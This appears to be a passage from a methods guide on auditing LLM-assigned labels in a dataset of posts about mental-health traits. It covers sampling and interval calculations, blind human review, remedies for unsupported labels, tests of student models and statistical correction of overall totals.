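A developer who tolerates up to 10% unsupported labels would accept this dataset based on the average, even though 88% of the unsupported labels are in a fifth of the data. If the inferred labels mostly concern one trait, such as depression, nearly a third of the labels the student learns that trait from will be unsupported.

Separate samples from the grounded and inferred labels would reveal this. The developers can divide the labels further, for example by trait, but each group then needs a large enough sample of its own. They also have to weight the results. If they check equal numbers of grounded and inferred labels, about 15.5% of the checked labels will fail. The rate for the whole dataset is

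0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 30% = 6.8%

A similar problem arose in *The As-If Machine* (2026), where a model had given 10.3% of survey responses a certain label. A random sample of 200 would have contained only about 20 of these, so the study chose half of its sample partly by the model's label and the other half at random. Choosing by label can make the model look more accurate than it is, so the study also reports agreement for the 100 randomly chosen responses alone.

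### How many labels to check

If a share *p* of the labels is unsupported, a random sample of *n* labels estimates that share with a 95% margin of error *m* of about 1.96 √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*). Solving for *n* gives

*n* = 1.96² × *p*(1 − *p*) / *m*²

For a rate near 10% and a margin of 3 percentage points, this is 3.84 × 0.1 × 0.9 / 0.03² ≈ 384.2, so the developers need about 385 labels from each group whose rate they want to know. For the inferred labels, where the true rate is 30%, a sample of 385 gives a margin of about 4.6 points, which is wide but still enough to show that the labels have a serious problem.

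The formula's approximation works badly for the grounded labels. In *On Efficient and Statistical Quality Estimation for Data Annotation*, Klie, Haladjian and colleagues (2024) warn against using it for rates near zero and recommend exact intervals. If 4 of 385 grounded labels fail, the approximate interval runs from almost zero to 2.1%, while an exact interval runs from about 0.3% to 2.6%.

The approximation fails completely when the sample contains no failures, because the margin is then zero, as if the dataset were certainly perfect. Suppose that 300 grounded labels all pass. If 1% of the grounded labels were unsupported, the chance of this result would be

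0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 4.9%

If a sample of 300 contains no failures, the failure rate could still be nearly 1%, or about 80 of the 8,000 grounded labels. As a rule of thumb, finding no failures in *n* checks rules out only failure rates above about 3/*n*.

These calculations assume that label errors are independent. Labels from the same post may share a mistake, so the sample should include at most one label per post. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026) similarly checks no more than one claim from each model response.

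Developers who only need to know whether a dataset's error rate is acceptable can often check fewer labels. In acceptance sampling, a method from manufacturing, an inspector sets an acceptable and an unacceptable error rate, then checks items one at a time until the result is clear enough. Klie and colleagues simulated this on a dataset of names in which 6.4% of sentences contained an error. With the limits set at 1% and 3%, the inspector needed about 92 checks on average, compared with 585 for a sample of fixed size. The reduction is smaller when the true rate falls between the two limits, and the method doesn't estimate the rate itself.

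### Silent texts and independent reviewers

A random sample may contain few silent texts, so the developers should add some. They can write short posts without relevant details, as Wang and Song did, or take real posts and delete the passage that supports a label. Someone then has to confirm that no remaining sentence implies the same label. The developers should report results for these texts separately, because the number added does not reflect how common silent texts are in the dataset.

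The rule of thumb applies here too, so an annotator that gives no substantive labels to 300 silent texts could still have a failure rate of nearly 1%. The audit also needs texts that clearly support a label, because an annotator that always abstained would pass a test made up entirely of silent texts.

Reviewers should not know which label the model chose. They can fill in the field themselves and quote the passage they relied on. In *When Models Disagree* (2026), a human annotator did this for 40 public comments before seeing any model's output. Alternatively, auditors can show reviewers several possible labels, including some the model rejected, and ask whether the text states or clearly implies each one, supports it only with a further assumption, or gives no evidence for it. *MisleadQA* (2026) similarly asked people whether a passage clearly supports a given answer, using a sample of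 150 items chosen before the annotation began.

Having another model judge the support would be cheaper, but its "supported" and "unsupported" verdicts may not be equally reliable. In *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, two annotators judged support without seeing an automatic checker's verdicts, and could also answer "cannot tell from evidence". Where the annotators agreed, they confirmed 97% of the checker's "supported" verdicts but only 65% of its "unsupported" ones. A developer who deleted every label such a checker flagged would lose many good labels.

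Models may be more useful for narrower checks. In *Fifty-Two Shades of Pig* (2026), an AI agent documented the datasets in an archive. Its instructions prohibited filling in fields from prior knowledge and required a quotation and its location for each decisive claim. A second agent looked up the sources and recorded whether each quotation was accurate, altered or missing. The authors then decided cases where the agents disagreed or confidence was low. A similar check could remove altered quotations from an audit sample before people read it.

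Many projects send people only the labels on which two models disagree, so nobody reviews the mistakes that the models share. The framework in *Double Triangle Annotation* therefore also sends a person a random sample of the labels on which the models agree, and an audit should do the same.

### What to do when labels fail

Before choosing a remedy, the developers should check whether unsupported labels have lower confidence than supported ones, using the annotator's stated probability that the text supports each label. They should do this separately for grounded and inferred labels. If supported and unsupported labels have about the same confidence, a confidence threshold won't help find the unsupported ones.

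Auditors should also set the acceptance threshold before they see the results. *ProofVerifier* (2026) did this for training data in which models had labelled mathematical proofs as correct or incorrect. The researchers divided the data into slices and compared each slice's labels with human judgments in up to three rounds, requiring 75%, 80% and then 90% agreement. They discarded any slice that failed a round, regardless of the average across slices. The remaining slices matched human judgments 94.3% of the time and supplied 20,904 training examples. Labelling that many by hand would have taken at least 1,200 hours.

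In the worked example, a limit of 3% would allow the grounded labels and reject the inferred ones. The developers then have five choices.

| Choice | Result in the example | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Drop the inferred labels | 8,000 labels remain, 80 of them unsupported | Loses 1,400 labels that had some support |
| Relabel with a clearer codebook | Unknown until a second audit | New wording can cause new errors |
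| Keep probabilities | All 2,000 remain, with less weight on doubtful ones | Little help if the unsupported labels have high confidence |
| Send cases to people | Reviewers could remove most of the 600 unsupported labels | Cost, and the reviewers' own mistakes |
| Restrict the use | The labels stay the same | Later users may ignore the restriction |

Dropping the labels is the safest choice if the student will label individuals. But the developers should usually keep the posts and change the label to "cannot determine", with the inference in its own field, because deleting the posts may leave the student with few examples of when to abstain. Relabelling makes sense when reviewers can identify a faulty clause in the codebook, as Tai and Li did. The second audit then needs new texts, because the developers have adapted the codebook to the old ones.

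Human review may be cheaper than developers expect. Checking all 2,000 inferred labels would cost about $166 at the rate Hakimi and colleagues paid crowd workers, although carefully judging whether each label is supported would probably cost more.

For larger datasets, *Probably Approximately Correct Labels* (2025) describes how to send experts only the items above an uncertainty threshold. The threshold is set so that, with high probability, the error rate of the whole dataset stays below a chosen limit. If the limit were 7%, the dataset in the example would already meet it with all 600 unsupported inferences left uncorrected. The developers would therefore have to apply the method to the inferred labels separately.

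Restricting how the labels are used is reasonable when they serve a purpose that tolerates errors, such as helping a crisis service find posts that need a second look.

### Testing the effect on student models

An audit shows how many labels are unsupported, but not how much they would change a student model. If training is cheap, the developers can run the comparison that is still missing from published research, here with four versions of the student:

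- with all 10,000 labels
- without the 2,000 inferred labels
- without 2,000 labels chosen at random
- with the 2,000 inferred labels changed to "cannot determine"

The version with random removals shows how much of any change comes from having less data. The last version shows whether examples of abstention help. Each version needs several training runs.

The developers should score the student models on new texts, using labels from people who judged only what each text supports rather than labels from the annotator model. They should report results separately for texts that lack evidence for a label and texts with clear evidence, because a student can improve on the first group just by abstaining more often on all texts.

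The test set has to be fairly large. Suppose the student trained on all the labels assigns a trait to 20% of 400 silent texts, and the student trained without the inferred labels assigns it to 10%. The margin of error on that 10-point difference is about 5 points, so the improvement is probably real. A difference of 2 points could easily be due to chance.

### Correcting totals with human labels

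Some users of the data need only an overall figure, such as the share of posts that report low mood. They can keep imperfect labels and correct the estimate with a random subset that people have labelled. Egami, Hinck and colleagues present one version of this method, design-based supervised learning, in *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference* (2023). They show that high accuracy isn't enough without a correction. In one simulation, the labels were 90% accurate, but uncorrected 95% confidence intervals contained the true value only 40% of the time.

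The method first learns to predict the human label from the annotator's label and other information about the text. It then measures how far off those predictions are on the texts that people labelled, and adjusts the total with the same kind of formula that Wang and Li apply to probabilities.

In the simplest case, the annotator's label serves as the prediction. Suppose an annotator assigns "low mood" to 30% of 10,000 posts, and people then label a random sample of 1,000. They remove the label from 80 posts and add it to 20 others, a net reduction of 60, or 6 percentage points, so the corrected share is 24%. This correction works however biased the annotator is, provided that every post had a known, nonzero chance of selection.

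Correcting a model's labels with human labels can be only slightly more accurate than using the human labels alone. Egami and colleagues tested the method with 100 human labels per task and an older annotator model. On a misinformation task, the annotator's uncorrected estimate was off by 9.0 points on average. The correction removed that bias and left a typical error of 4.3 points, compared with 5.0 for the human labels alone. On a toxicity task, where the annotator was only 57% accurate, the typical errors were 4.9 and 5.0 points, so the annotator's labels added almost nothing. Baumann and colleagues found that using 1,000 human labels alone reduced the rate of wrong conclusions to about 20%, which was lower on average than the rate for any method that also used a model's labels. Researchers with that many human labels should first check whether they need the model's labels.

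The correction does not repair individual labels, so it can't clean a training set. If people check one post in ten, and the annotator assigned "low mood" (1) to a post where a person did not (0), the corrected value for that post is

1 + 10 × (0 − 1) = −9

Values like these average out to the right total, but they make no sense as labels for single posts. The 9,000 unchecked posts keep the labels the annotator gave them.

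In *Design-Based Supervised Learning with Noisy Human Labels*, Chew and Williams (2026) measured the effect of errors in human labels. They simulated coders who made mistakes, especially on the same difficult texts, and estimated a relationship whose true strength was 1. Even with the standard correction, the estimates were 0.41 to 0.85 too low, and none of the confidence intervals contained the true value. Combining two coders' labels did not help, because the coders shared many errors.

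They propose having an expert review a random sample of the human-labelled texts, including some the coders agreed on. In their simulations, this removed nearly all the bias. They suggest that people label 10% to 20% of the texts and that an expert reviews 10% to 25% of those. For 10,000 posts, that means 1,000 to 2,000 human labels and 100 to 500 expert reviews. But the correction depends on the expert's standard, so if the expert also considers the choir post evidence of depression, the corrected total will include it.
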